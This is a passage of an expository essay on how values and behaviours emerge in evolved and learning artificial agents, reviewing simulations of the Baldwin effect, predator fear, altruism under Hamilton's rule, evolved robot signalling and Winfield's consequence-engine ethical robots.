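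Learning again did better than evolution, and the two combined did better than either alone. But adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps, and populations that evolved without learning did worse than agents wandering at random. Selection has little time to work in 2,000 steps, but that doesn't explain why evolution alone did harm.

The learning-only result is also odd, because no selection had shaped those agents' evaluation networks over generations, so many of them should have judged plants as bad or carnivores as good. Perhaps the agents with helpful evaluations lived longer and kept their populations going. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo didn't test this, so the advantage of learning is not yet evidence that the agents had good values to learn from.

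The design of the agents' brains affected survival more than whether the agents evolved. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of rules that could also learn and evolve, mean survival rose to 1,277 steps. Rule-based agents that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, longer than neural agents that both learned and evolved.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also change what evolves. In the Baldwin effect, a trait becomes innate because it was first learned, though Papineau, in *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect*, leaves open whether this ever happens. The effect needs only ordinary selection, although it resembles Lamarck's idea that parents pass on what they have learned. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) calls a simulation Lamarckian if it copies a parent's learned changes directly into the offspring.

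Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan modelled the effect in 1987, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Their organisms had 20 possible connections, and only one setting of all 20 was useful. If genes fixed every connection at random, one organism in 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) would have the right network. The others would be equally useless, so selection could not favour any of them over the rest.

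In Hinton and Nowlan's starting population, a quarter of the genes switched their connection on, a quarter switched it off, and half left it open to learning. An organism can learn the right network if none of its fixed connections is wrong, which for 20 connections has a probability of 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 315. In each of its 1,000 learning trials, an organism tries a random setting of its open connections. An organism with 10 open connections needs 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 trials on average, while one with 5 needs 32. Faster learners leave more offspring, so genes that fix a connection correctly tend to spread, although no organism passes on anything it learned.

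Learning has a drawback in this model, because slow learners have fewer offspring. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* criticizes later research for concentrating on the benefits of learning and neglecting the drawbacks. Both matter to the argument, because learning keeps alive organisms that lack the right instinct, while its drawbacks give an advantage to descendants that have it.

### Shielding

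Ackley and Littman reported a Baldwin effect in one population that survived for millions of steps. They inferred what selection was acting on from how fast different genes changed, since harmless mutations accumulate while harmful ones disappear. Early in the run, the genes for judging plants were relatively stable. The agents still had to learn to approach food, so they needed to be born judging it good. Later, the genes for approaching plants became more stable than the genes for judging them, which suggests the agents were now born with the behaviour.

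An agent that approaches food by instinct can feed itself no matter how its evaluation network rates plants. Mutations can then damage the evaluation network with little effect on the agent's fitness. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because a well-adapted action network protects a badly adapted evaluation network from selection.

The protection doesn't last, because the agent goes on learning. An agent might be born with a 95 per cent chance of stepping towards a nearby plant but a negative weight for plants. Every approach would then lower its evaluation and weaken the instinct. If the chance fell by one percentage point each time, it would still be 75 per cent after 20 approaches. By then the agent could have reproduced several times and passed on both the good instinct and the bad judgement. If the instinct later mutated, or the world changed, its descendants would learn the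 wrong thing. In Ackley and Littman's account, the Baldwin effect helped the population to survive for so long, and shielding contributed to its eventual extinction.

It is hard to say what a shielded agent values. Its choices favour food, but the mechanism it learns from treats food as bad. An experimenter could expose the conflict by swapping the agent's controls, so that the command for north moved it south. The agent would then have to relearn how to move, and it would learn to avoid plants.

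The evidence for all this is thin. It comes from a single population, and *Chapter 3* says only that the gene data "purportedly" show learned behaviour becoming innate. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo note that the original effects appeared over runs of more than 3 million steps, so their short runs could not test them. Building agents with one part that evolves and another that learns is not enough either, as *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) concedes about its own design. A better test would take newborns from successive generations, switch off their learning, and measure how often they approached food. Repeating this in populations that had never been able to learn would show whether learning had made the difference.

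John Batali and William Grundy examined the evaluating part more closely in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996). They argued that learning can guide evolution in the way Baldwin described only if animals have an innate ability to judge how their actions affect their fitness, and that this ability must evolve along with the behaviour being judged. Some of their simulated populations evolved such judgements, but with systematic distortions. These distortions could make behaviour more adaptive, much as a penalty for thirst helped Singh and colleagues' agents to eat.

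### Prey that inherit a fear of predators

Fear of predators is a natural candidate for an inherited reward, because an animal can't learn from being eaten. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated prey and predators to find out when such a fear evolves. Their prey inherit only a reward or penalty for seeing a predator, whereas Parisi and Petrosino's robots inherited the reaction itself. Every newborn starts with a random neural network and has to learn what to do.

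The animals are discs in a walled square. Prey eat food, and predators eat prey, by touching it with their front. Both have sensors covering the 120 degrees ahead. One food item appears every two steps, up to a limit of 600. An animal's energy largely determines whether it breeds or dies, and age also raises the risk of death. No fitness function ranks the animals. Prey usually need 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce, while predators need 240 to 260. A caught prey typically supplies only 6 to 10 units, so a predator needs dozens of catches to reproduce.

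At each step, an animal's reward is

r = w<sub>eat</sub> n + 0.01 w<sub>act</sub> (f/F) + 0.1 w<sub>prey</sub> s<sub>prey</sub> + 0.1 w<sub>pred</sub> s<sub>pred</sub>

Here *n* is the number of items the agent has just eaten, and f/F is the force of its movement as a fraction of the maximum. The signals s<sub>prey</sub> and s<sub>pred</sub> measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in range to 1 for contact. Offspring inherit the four weights, *w*, with mutations. In a prey animal, Kanagawa and Doya call a negative w<sub>pred</sub> fear and a positive w<sub>prey</sub> a social reward.

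A prey animal might have reward weights of 10 for eating, 5 for moving, 4 for seeing prey and −20 for seeing predators. If it moves at full force while sensing another prey at a signal of 0.5 and a predator at 0.8, it gets 0.05 for moving, 0.2 for seeing the prey and −1.6 for seeing the predator, a total of −1.35. About seven such steps cancel out the reward of 10 from a meal. If its weight for predators were +20 instead, the total would be 1.85, and the animal would learn to seek out such scenes.

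Kanagawa and Doya ran each condition five times, with 10.24 million steps per run and a different random seed each time so that chance events varied. All the weights started near zero. Under the default conditions, the prey went through 473 to 501 generations and the predators through 47 to 59.

### Two ways of living with predators

The reward for eating became positive in both species, and prey also evolved a reward for moving. Fear was less predictable, becoming the dominant pattern in three of the five default runs. In the other two, seeds 2 and 4, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong social reward. Predators in those runs evolved almost no reward for seeing prey, perhaps because the prey were coming to them.

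Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups made individual avoidance less necessary. They looked for support in seed 1, where the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lineage had mainly positive weights for predators and formed larger groups. The other was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lived side by side until the more solitary lineage overtook the social one between 8 and 9 million steps.

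This supports the idea that there are two workable strategies, but it doesn't show that grouping made attraction to predators safe. To test that, an experimenter could fix the social reward at zero and see whether attraction still evolved. The measure of avoidance is also ambiguous. Because the sensors face forwards, a prey animal can escape the penalty by turning until the predator is out of view. Its inherited "fear" is a dislike of seeing predators, which usually, but not always, leads it to run from them.

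Kanagawa and Doya next varied the food supply and the width of the predators' mouths, which determines how easily they catch prey. In a final experiment, they replaced predators with stationary pitfalls, and an animal lost 10 units of energy each time it collided with one. The table gives average populations and omits the runs they excluded from their comparisons, mostly because a species had died out.

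| Condition | Runs used | Prey | Predators | Prey's reward for seeing the danger | Prey's reward for seeing prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mouths | 5 of 5 | 398 | 23.5 | Least negative of the three mouth sizes | Lowest of the three |
| Default | 5 of 5 | 349 | 23.1 | Negative in three runs, positive in two | Positive in most runs |
| Large mouths | 5 of 6 | 331 | 22.2 | Most negative of the three | Highest of the three |
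| Less food | 5 of 6 | 375 | 18.5 | Close to default | More often negative |
| More food | 5 of 13 | 342 | 25.4 | Mostly positive | Less often negative |
| Pitfalls | 5 of 7 | 424 | None | Positive in every run | Negative in every run |

The results are clearest for mouth size, where better hunters produced more fear even though there were no more of them. The results for food make it harder to argue that fear simply tracks danger. Where food was plentiful, there were more predators, yet most prey evolved to like seeing them. That condition lost 8 of its 13 runs, though, so the surviving populations may be unusual.

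The same problem affects a surprising result among the predators, whose average reward for eating became negative when they had large mouths. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint keeps the prey from collapsing. But they excluded one large-mouthed run, in which the predators had a strong appetite, the prey crashed, and the predators died out. Leaving that run out makes restraint look more typical than it was.

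The pitfall experiment tested a rival hypothesis, that fear evolves towards anything that causes harm. This predicts that the animals would evolve a dislike of pits, but in all five runs they evolved a liking for them, apparently because food collected around the pits. Many animals died there, but some survived three or four collisions. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that a predator's active hunting plays an important part in the evolution of fear.

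The experiment can't isolate the effect of hunting, because the pits differed from predators in several ways. They didn't move, they were less deadly, their number stayed constant, and they changed where the food was. A fairer comparison would use deadly pits with food spread evenly around them, or predators that killed on contact but never gave chase.

### What the designers left to evolution

The prey-predator simulation tested the view that living with predators is bound to produce a fear of them, and two of the five default runs had the opposite result. The simulation also showed that a population can evolve values its designers hadn't chosen, since the weights started near zero and could move in either direction. However, because the thousands of animals in one run share ancestors and a history, each condition provides only about five independent results. These are enough to show that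 both outcomes are possible, but too few to estimate how often each should occur.

Kanagawa and Doya chose which inputs the reward equation could include, and evolution set their weights. Prey received separate signals for predators and other prey, so they could evolve a fear of predators without first evolving the ability to recognise them. They could not evolve a fear of open spaces or a liking for particular companions. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, hunger changes the value of food, but it could not do so here because the reward equation did not include the prey's energy level.

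### Objectives written by language models

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) removed much of this restriction by having language models write whole reward functions as short programs. Each member of the population is a reward program paired with a policy trained on it. The system tests every policy on every reward in the population. A reward survives only if its own policy scores highest on it and also beats a policy that acts at random.

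Suppose a population has three objectives for a simulated two-legged cheetah, and a random policy scores 5 on each.

| Policy | Score for running | Score for jumping | Score for crawling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| Jumper | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Crawler | 30 | 10 | 60 |

The running and jumping policies survive, but the crawling policy doesn't, because the running policy does better at crawling. The surviving policies stay as they are, and the system adds new objectives in two stages. One language model, the Planner, reads the scores, picks up to three parent objectives and describes a change to make. Another, the Mutator, turns the description into code. The system then trains a new policy on that code from scratch.

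Bolouri and colleagues tested this on a card-handling world and three simulated bodies, with three runs of each. They compared it with two simpler methods. One mutated surviving objectives without a Planner, and the other generated new objectives without reference to existing ones. To measure diversity, they scored each policy on all the rewards and compared the patterns of scores. The distance between two policies ranges from 0, for identical patterns, to 1, for success on entirely different rewards. The average distance in the final populations was 0.38 with the Planner, 0.22 without it, and 0.16 when new objectives were generated independently. Policies were about as skilled at their own objectives with the Planner as without it.

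Comparing behaviour in this way matters because two reward programs can look different and still produce the same policy. Diversity can also collapse. In one run of the card world, a policy trained on an arithmetic objective was also the best at several others. Those objectives disappeared, and the population narrowed until the Planner proposed new ones. By contrast, social and fearful prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation coexisted for millions of steps without intervention to keep them distinct.

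Each method's diversity was measured with rewards that the method itself had supplied, so the diversity figures need some care. A separate test avoided this problem by using ten card tasks that Bolouri and colleagues had chosen beforehand. They froze 15 policies from each method and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 episodes, the controller using Habitats policies beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in 62 per cent of comparisons. The figures for the other two methods were 53 and 47 per cent. This ranking is tentative because each method was run only three times.

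Habitats is an engineering method and would make a poor model of how values form in nature. Its variation comes from language models that have learned from human writing and have information about how diverse the population is, whereas mutations depend on neither. For example, the cheetah learned to gallop backwards because the Planner had specified a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop". The choice of language model also had a large effect. In the card world, final diversity was 110 per cent higher with Gemini 4 Argon than with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

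Selection also works differently in Habitats. A prey animal's tastes persist if they help it live and breed, but agents in Habitats don't eat or reproduce. An objective persists there because the policy trained on it scores higher on it than any other policy does. An objective that rewarded a body for using up its energy as fast as possible could therefore survive indefinitely.

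## Evolved robots that help, signal and mislead

Kanagawa and Doya's prey inherited tastes and had to learn how to act on them, but the robots in most experiments on group behaviour don't learn. They inherit neural networks whose connection strengths stay fixed for life, so they have a policy but no reward function. Researchers have used these robots to study when animals help, inform or mislead one another.

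### Hamilton's rule

Because biological altruism lowers the helper's own fitness, one might expect selection to remove it. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why it can survive: relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes, including any that promote helping. An altruistic behaviour spreads when

rb − c > 0,

where *c* is the fitness that the helper loses, *b* is the fitness that the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, or how much more alike they are genetically than two random members of the population. Dividing by *b* gives the same condition as r > c/b.

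Biologists can rarely test the rule quantitatively because they cannot measure *b* and *c* well, even in bacteria. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by choosing both numbers. They simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed eight food items towards a white wall. Each robot's network had 33 evolved connection weights and three outputs. Two outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the credit for an item. Keeping the credit earned the robot *c*, while sharing it earned the robot nothing and split *b* equally among the other seven.

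The experimenters controlled relatedness by cloning. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, each clone has six copies of itself among its seven companions, and the outsider has none. On average, the proportion of a shared benefit that reaches the sharer's own clones is (7 × 6/7 + 0)/8 = 0.75. The table shows the calculation for two of the treatments with *b* set to 1.

| | Relatedness 0.75, c/b 0.25 | Relatedness 0.25, c/b 0.75 |
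|---|---|---|
| Make-up of each group | Seven clones and one outsider | Clones in sets of three, three and two |
| Cost of sharing an item | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average benefit to the sharer's clones | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| rb − c | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prediction | Sharing spreads | Sharing disappears |

Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b and ran 20 separate populations in each of the 25 treatments. Every population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations from random weights. Sharing became nearly universal where relatedness exceeded c/b and nearly vanished where relatedness was lower. When the two were equal, selection should have no effect on sharing, so its level should drift. As expected, the average level stayed close to its starting point of one half, and populations varied more than ten times as much as in the other treatments.

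The design made much of this result likely. The effects of sharing were additive, so sharing an item took the same amount from the sharer and gave the same amount to the others however many other robots shared. In nature, the value of help often depends on who else is helping. The robots also had an output whose only function was to share, so a way of helping did not have to evolve. Given that output and those fixed effects, the direction of selection follows almost as directly as it does in the table.

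The robots' genomes could still have made the prediction fail. Derivations of the rule usually assume that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. In these robots, the sharing output drew on the same three internal neurons as the wheels, so a mutation that made a robot share could also have ruined its steering. Waibel and colleagues tested mutations in 4,000 evolved robots from each of the two treatments in the table. About 40 per cent of the mutations in one treatment and 44 per cent in the other changed foraging performance by more than a quarter. In nearly 60 per cent of cases, the effect of a mutation depended on whether the robot carried another one. The rule still predicted where sharing would evolve, which extends it to genomes where mutations have large effects and genes interact. Testing it without additive payoffs would take a new experiment, perhaps with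 food that was worth more when several robots shared.

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which the robots had no sharing switch, so altruism had to arise from the way they moved. Robots in groups of ten could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A small token earned one point for the robot that delivered it, and a large one earned one point for every robot in the group. If two robots could deliver six small tokens in the time it takes to deliver one large one, each would earn 3 points from the small tokens but only 1 from the large one. The group would earn 6 points in total from the small tokens and 10 from the large one. Unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while clones mostly pushed large ones. The later experiment, in simulation, was the quantitative test of Hamilton's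 rule, though Winfield credits this one with confirming the rule quantitatively.

### Why reciprocity rarely evolves

Under Hamilton's rule, altruism cannot spread among strangers, whose relatedness is zero. Strangers might still exchange help, and game theory models show that animals that help only helpful partners can spread through a selfish population. Yet biologists have found relatively few clear cases of such reciprocity outside humans. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) looked for the reason in the mechanics of behaviour.

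They simulated populations of 100 robots that foraged in pairs. Sometimes a robot got stuck and changed from green to blue. On average it took 2,000 units of time to come free by itself, or 400 if its partner stayed within a centimetre of it. A helper therefore gave up about 400 units of foraging time, plus travel time, to save its partner 1,600.

In the first phase the robots had no memory. André and Nolfi ran twenty simulations of 500 generations each, ten in which each robot's partner was its own clone and ten in which partners were unrelated. They measured how readily the best robots freed a stuck partner, and how often they freed one by accident when it was invisible to them. The clones' helping rate was 0.151, compared with an accidental rate of 0.039. Robots that had evolved with unrelated partners had a helping rate of 0.006, below their accidental rate of 0.042. They were avoiding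 stuck partners, probably because a robot that collides with one has trouble getting away.

In the second phase, each robot had a memory neuron that registered how often its partner had freed it. Ten populations of unrelated pairs evolved for 2,000 generations. These robots did not help significantly more than robots without memory, and the help a robot had received did not affect how much help it gave.

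The network may have been incapable of reciprocity, or reciprocity may have given the robots no advantage. André and Nolfi ruled out the first explanation by rewarding robots for helping only when the memory signal was high, which produced a "Reciprocator" that helped only helpful partners. To test the second, they measured how well Reciprocators did with different partners. Reciprocators did poorly when rare among selfish robots but could take over once they were common enough. When the experimenters added about one Reciprocator per generation to evolving populations, helping persisted in all 15 runs.

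The obstacle was the number of changes needed to turn a selfish robot into a good reciprocator. André and Nolfi bred 62 reciprocating networks to be as similar as possible to a selfish one. The networks still differed from it in an average of 25 of their 182 connection weights, and the closest differed in 15. Halfway versions did badly. Some were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to eat, and others collided with them and stayed put. Selection can usually improve a clumsy new behaviour step by step, but a clumsy reciprocator gains nothing until many others reciprocate too.

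The figure of 15 is for the shortest route the search found, and there may be a shorter one. Mutation was also frequent. The experimenters stored each weight as eight binary digits and gave each digit a 1 per cent chance of changing, so a newborn carried about 15 changes on average (182 × 8 × 0.01). At that rate, a finely balanced behaviour is hard to keep as well as to find. The steady supply of new Reciprocators may have hidden how fast the trait decayed. André and Nolfi could check this by cutting off the supply.

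Even so, this experiment was a harder test of theory than the test of Hamilton's rule. Game-theoretic models gave reason to expect reciprocity to evolve, and the robots had a memory designed for it, but it didn't appear. It also failed to appear under two starting conditions meant to favor it. Populations that began with robots that always helped soon stopped helping, and robots that had been paired with a clone half the time while evolving did not become reciprocators when their partners were later all strangers.

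### Signals near food and poison

A robot can also help others by showing them where the food is. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put colonies of ten simulated robots in a three-metre-square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was on top of one. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was on the food and lost a point if it was on the poison. Each robot had a ring of blue lights that the others could see.

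The fitness function neither rewarded nor penalized using the lights. But only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. The experimenters varied relatedness and whether they selected the best individuals or the best colonies, with 20 populations in each treatment. They compared these populations with others whose blue lights they had disabled.

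| Colony members | Selection favours | Performance with lights | Where robots signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Better | Near food in 12 populations, near poison in 8 |
| Clones | Best individuals | Better | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Better | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Worse | Away from food |

In the first treatment, blue light attracted robots in all 12 populations that signalled near food and repelled them in 7 of the 8 that signalled near poison. Populations that signalled near food scored higher on average (260 compared with 197), but no population switched systems in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have disrupted communication. In the third treatment, unrelated robots also evolved helpful signals when selection acted on whole colonies.

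When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they tended to light up far from the food, yet robots in 17 of the 20 populations still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved first, when robots flashed at random and the crowd at the food made that area brightest. Flashing elsewhere would then have drawn competitors away from the food. In *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) warn engineers that even a slight mismatch between a robot's interests and its group's can worsen the group's results, including its communication.

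Mitri, Floreano and Keller traced the process generation by generation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009). They first forced unrelated robots to flash at random. Robots that found the food stayed there, so blue light built up around it, and after nine generations the others were heading for the light. The light was a cue, information that an individual reveals without having evolved to do so.

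They then let the flashing evolve. To measure how much the light gave away, they divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by brightness, and recorded the fraction of the time, p<sub>q</sub>, that the food lay in the quarter with rank *q*. The uncertainty about the food's direction is H = −Σ p<sub>q</sub> log p<sub>q</sub>, and the information in the light is

I = (H<sub>max</sub> − H) / H<sub>max</sub>,

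where H<sub>max</sub> is the uncertainty when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. Information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It would have this value if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time. The light was now drawing crowds to the food, so selection favoured robots that stayed dark there, and the information fell sharply over the next 30 generations.

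Lighting up at the food never died out. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up there did a robot less harm and selection against it weakened. Eventually new mutations reintroduced the behaviour as fast as selection removed it. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up at the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time they were there.

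These results make it less clear whether the robots were misleading one another or only hiding information. The index can't distinguish the two, because it measures how predictable the food's direction is, and light that always pointed away from the food would also score 1. Under the definition in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), which requires no motive, a signal is deceptive if its receivers do worse than if they had not perceived it.

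*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, allows a rough test of that definition. The experiment compared five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their blue light indicated the food and the better they foraged. In populations that couldn't see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to foraging. Unrelated robots that could see the light foraged worse than unrelated robots that couldn't, which fits the definition of deception. But the two groups had evolved separately and could have differed in other ways. A more direct test would block the blue light from robots that had evolved to see it and check whether they found more food.

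Accidental cues can also replace a signal that the designers had in mind. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) gave simulated senders a signal whose strength they could adjust to tell receivers at a nest which of five sites had food. In 40 populations, the senders returned to the nest at different times depending on where the food was, instead of varying the signal, and the receivers evolved to use the timing. When the experimenters removed this cue by fixing the senders' speed and direction, signals of varying strength did evolve. They worked better than timing, but communication took 42 times as many generations to appear. As with reciprocity, selection favored the behavior that was useful in its early stages, even though another behavior eventually worked better.

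### From simulation to physical robots

All these signalling populations evolved in software, because running hundreds of generations with so many physical robots is impractical. Floreano and colleagues then loaded an evolved genome into real robots with tracks, cameras and blue lights, and reported that the robots behaved as they had in the simulation. They supported this with a film but did not compare scores, so the match is hard to judge.

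Evolved signalling has also been tested in robots that must move together through an arena without falling into holes or off its edges. *Self-Organisation and Communication in Groups of Simulated and Physical Robots* compares no signalling, handwritten signalling rules, and fully evolved signalling. The fully evolved version was the most efficient in simulation, and the controllers were robust enough to run on physical robots.

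Such transfers can fail. Floreano and Keller explain that evolving robots may come to depend on quirks of their environment, and can perform much worse when those quirks are missing or when the simulator's physics is inaccurate. Engineers can reduce the problem by testing each robot in several environments, adding noise to the least reliable parts of the simulator, correcting the simulator against real robots as evolution proceeds, or letting the robots adapt during their lives.

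A successful transfer shows that the robots' steering and signalling work in the real world. It would show little about the sharing in Waibel and colleagues' experiment, because a robot that shared its food would look the same as one that kept it. The third output only changed how the experimenters' program credited the item.

### A policy or a value?

The robots in these group experiments had no reward to learn from, and the experimenters did not test which outcomes the robots would pursue in changed conditions, so the evidence concerns only what the robots did. Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020), in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, describe the signals that have evolved in robot swarms as triggering hard-wired reactions and staying fixed after deployment.

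One study put evolved robots in unfamiliar conditions, but it measured how well they performed. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, evolved 20 populations of cloned groups in identical environments. In 11 populations the robots signalled only at the food, while in the other nine they also used a second colour elsewhere. When each population foraged separately, the single-signal robots did better, scoring 0.196 against 0.168. When the experimenters mixed robots from different populations in one arena, the single-signal robots did worse, scoring 0.111 against 0.140. The second signal made foraging more robust to competition, but we can't tell from these scores what either kind of robot was trying to bring about.

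A defender of robot values can reply that a value does not have to be learned any more than an instinct does. A functional account identifies a value by the role it plays, so a stable disposition that governs an agent's choices is enough. Braitenberg's vehicle 3c had a minimal value because its wiring weighed light against heat. André and Nolfi's clones had one too, because they stopped foraging when they saw a stuck partner.

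Floreano and Keller describe an even better candidate, a robot evolved over 200 generations on real hardware. Its fitness depended on driving fast and staying away from walls, but it had to recharge its simulated battery at a black patch near a lamp. The evolved robot explored widely and returned to the patch only when its charge was down to about 10 per cent. Recharging did not directly add to its fitness, yet the robot's attraction to the patch depended on its need for energy, as a bodily account of value would predict.

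The defender is right that learning isn't required, and these robots do seem to have minimal values, but it is less clear what they value. The clones might favour their partner's release, or they might favour being close to something blue, since the two went together throughout their evolution. The case that Waibel and colleagues' robots value one another's welfare is weaker. They couldn't sense whether another robot had been fed, so they would go on sharing exactly as before if an experimenter secretly threw away everything they shared.

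Experimenters could test what the clones favour, but they would have to evolve pairs that could remember the effects of their own actions, in arenas where the way to free a stuck partner varied. Sometimes a robot would have to stay close to its partner, and sometimes it would have to drive onto a marked patch of floor. The clones would need memory because a robot with fixed weights and no memory can't discover that the way to free its partner has changed.

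The experimenters would then stop evolution and put the robots in an arena where only pushing a block freed the partner, a method none of their ancestors had encountered. Robots that favoured their partner's release should switch to the block after discovering its effect by chance, while robots that were only attracted to blue should keep crowding around the partner. In a control arena, pushing the block would turn the partner green but leave it stuck. Robots that favoured only the colour change would keep pushing the block there, while robots that favoured release would look for something else that worked. The experimenters could also vary how much food a robot had to give up to free its partner, to see whether it made the same trade-off across arenas.

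## Robots programmed with an ethical rule

It was hard to tell what the evolved robots favoured, because nobody had chosen it for them. Some roboticists instead write a value into a robot as an explicit rule and then study how the robot behaves.

### The consequence engine

In 2014 Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built a robot that acts on predictions about what will happen to somebody else. Winfield describes the work in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), on the robotics site Robohub, and begins with a thought experiment. A robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight on and fall in, or turn right and bump into the person. A robot that considers only itself will stand still or turn left. If it can also predict the person's path, bumping into them becomes the best option, because the collision keeps them out of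 the hole.

The robot gets its predictions from a consequence engine, a simulator that runs inside it alongside its ordinary controller. The simulator contains a model of the surroundings, models of the robot and of anyone nearby, and an exact copy of the controller. It tries out the robot's possible next actions one at a time, typically about 30 of them every half second, according to Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*. Each predicted outcome gets a danger score: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. The thought experiment could be scored like this:

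| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |

Under the ethical rule, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person, so here it turns right and accepts the collision. Winfield compares the rule to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

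The program on the physical robots worked slightly differently. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that it scored each action on progress towards the robot's goal, danger to the robot, danger to others and closeness to them, and chose the action with the highest weighted total. Enough progress could in principle outweigh somebody's safety, so the team picked weights that prevented this.

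The team used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and gave the ethical robot the position of a virtual hole. A second e-puck, standing in for the person, could not detect the hole and drove straight toward it. In every run, the ethical robot set off for its own goal, changed course when its simulator predicted that the other robot would fall in, and cut in front of that robot, whose collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole.

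In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) tested the priorities more fully on Nao humanoids. Their robot avoided a dangerous spot when left to itself but walked to it when ordered. When its companion was heading for danger, the robot disobeyed an order to go elsewhere until it had stopped the companion. To stop the companion, it went closer to the danger than the companion did.

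### Two robots in danger

Winfield's team felt that their 2014 paper needed more than "we built it and it works just fine", so they added a second endangered e-puck robot and arranged the start so that the ethical robot would detect both at about the same time. They gave it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule and partly because they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

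Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of the other two e-pucks 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. The failures were puzzling because the robot had time to save one. Videos showed that it would start towards one e-puck, detect the other, and turn towards that one instead, which Winfield calls dithering.

The ethical robot can fail to save either robot because its engine makes a fresh decision every half second, without taking the last one into account. Suppose the two endangered robots lie in opposite directions. The ethical robot needs six half-second steps to reach either, and both will fall in after nine. The two rescues score the same, so a small error in a measured position can tip the choice either way. Each step towards one robot adds two steps to the rescue of the other, because the ethical robot has to undo it. After one such step, the rescue takes eight steps in all and still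 succeeds. After two, it would take ten, and both robots fall in.

Each of those choices follows the rule, since both rescues are equally good at the time. But the simulator evaluates one action at a time, so no score includes the time lost by changing course. The robot made 22 of 66 possible rescues. If there was time for one rescue in every run, a robot that chose between the two by coin toss at the start and stuck to that choice would have made at least 33. Repeating the experiment with such a robot would test the explanation, which is based on watching the videos.

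The Nao version guards against needless switching by imposing an action only if that action's score beats the next best by at least 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield added this margin to cope with noise and tested it with only one companion in danger. In a balanced dilemma, the rule applied literally would impose neither rescue, because the two rescues' scores would be too close. Adding a bonus to the score of whichever rescue was already under way would address needless switching more directly.

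### When the rule is correct and someone still falls

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine to examine it with a model checker, software that explores every possible run of a program instead of a sample. They gave the engine four actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision and the robot in a collision. Each action has 16 possible combinations, so the four actions together give 16<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 cases. The check proved that the engine chooses an action it predicts will put a person in the hole only if every other action would do so too.

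They also put the program into a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre and the robot and two people along one side. At each step, each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. One never fell in, and the other fell in with a probability of 72 per cent.

The robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until they had moved. It therefore moved first to the far corner, the closest point to its goal that it could reach safely, which left the hole between it and the second person. The robot followed its rule correctly throughout, but a move it made before it could detect any danger prevented it from rescuing the second person. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine cannot take into account that an action may lead to a situation with only bad options. The 72 per cent figure is weak evidence about physical robots, because the simulated robot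 could cross the whole grid in one step.

These results and the dithering cast doubt on the assumption that a robot with a sound rule about outcomes will produce good outcomes. Checking only the rule would not have revealed either problem.

### The shell game

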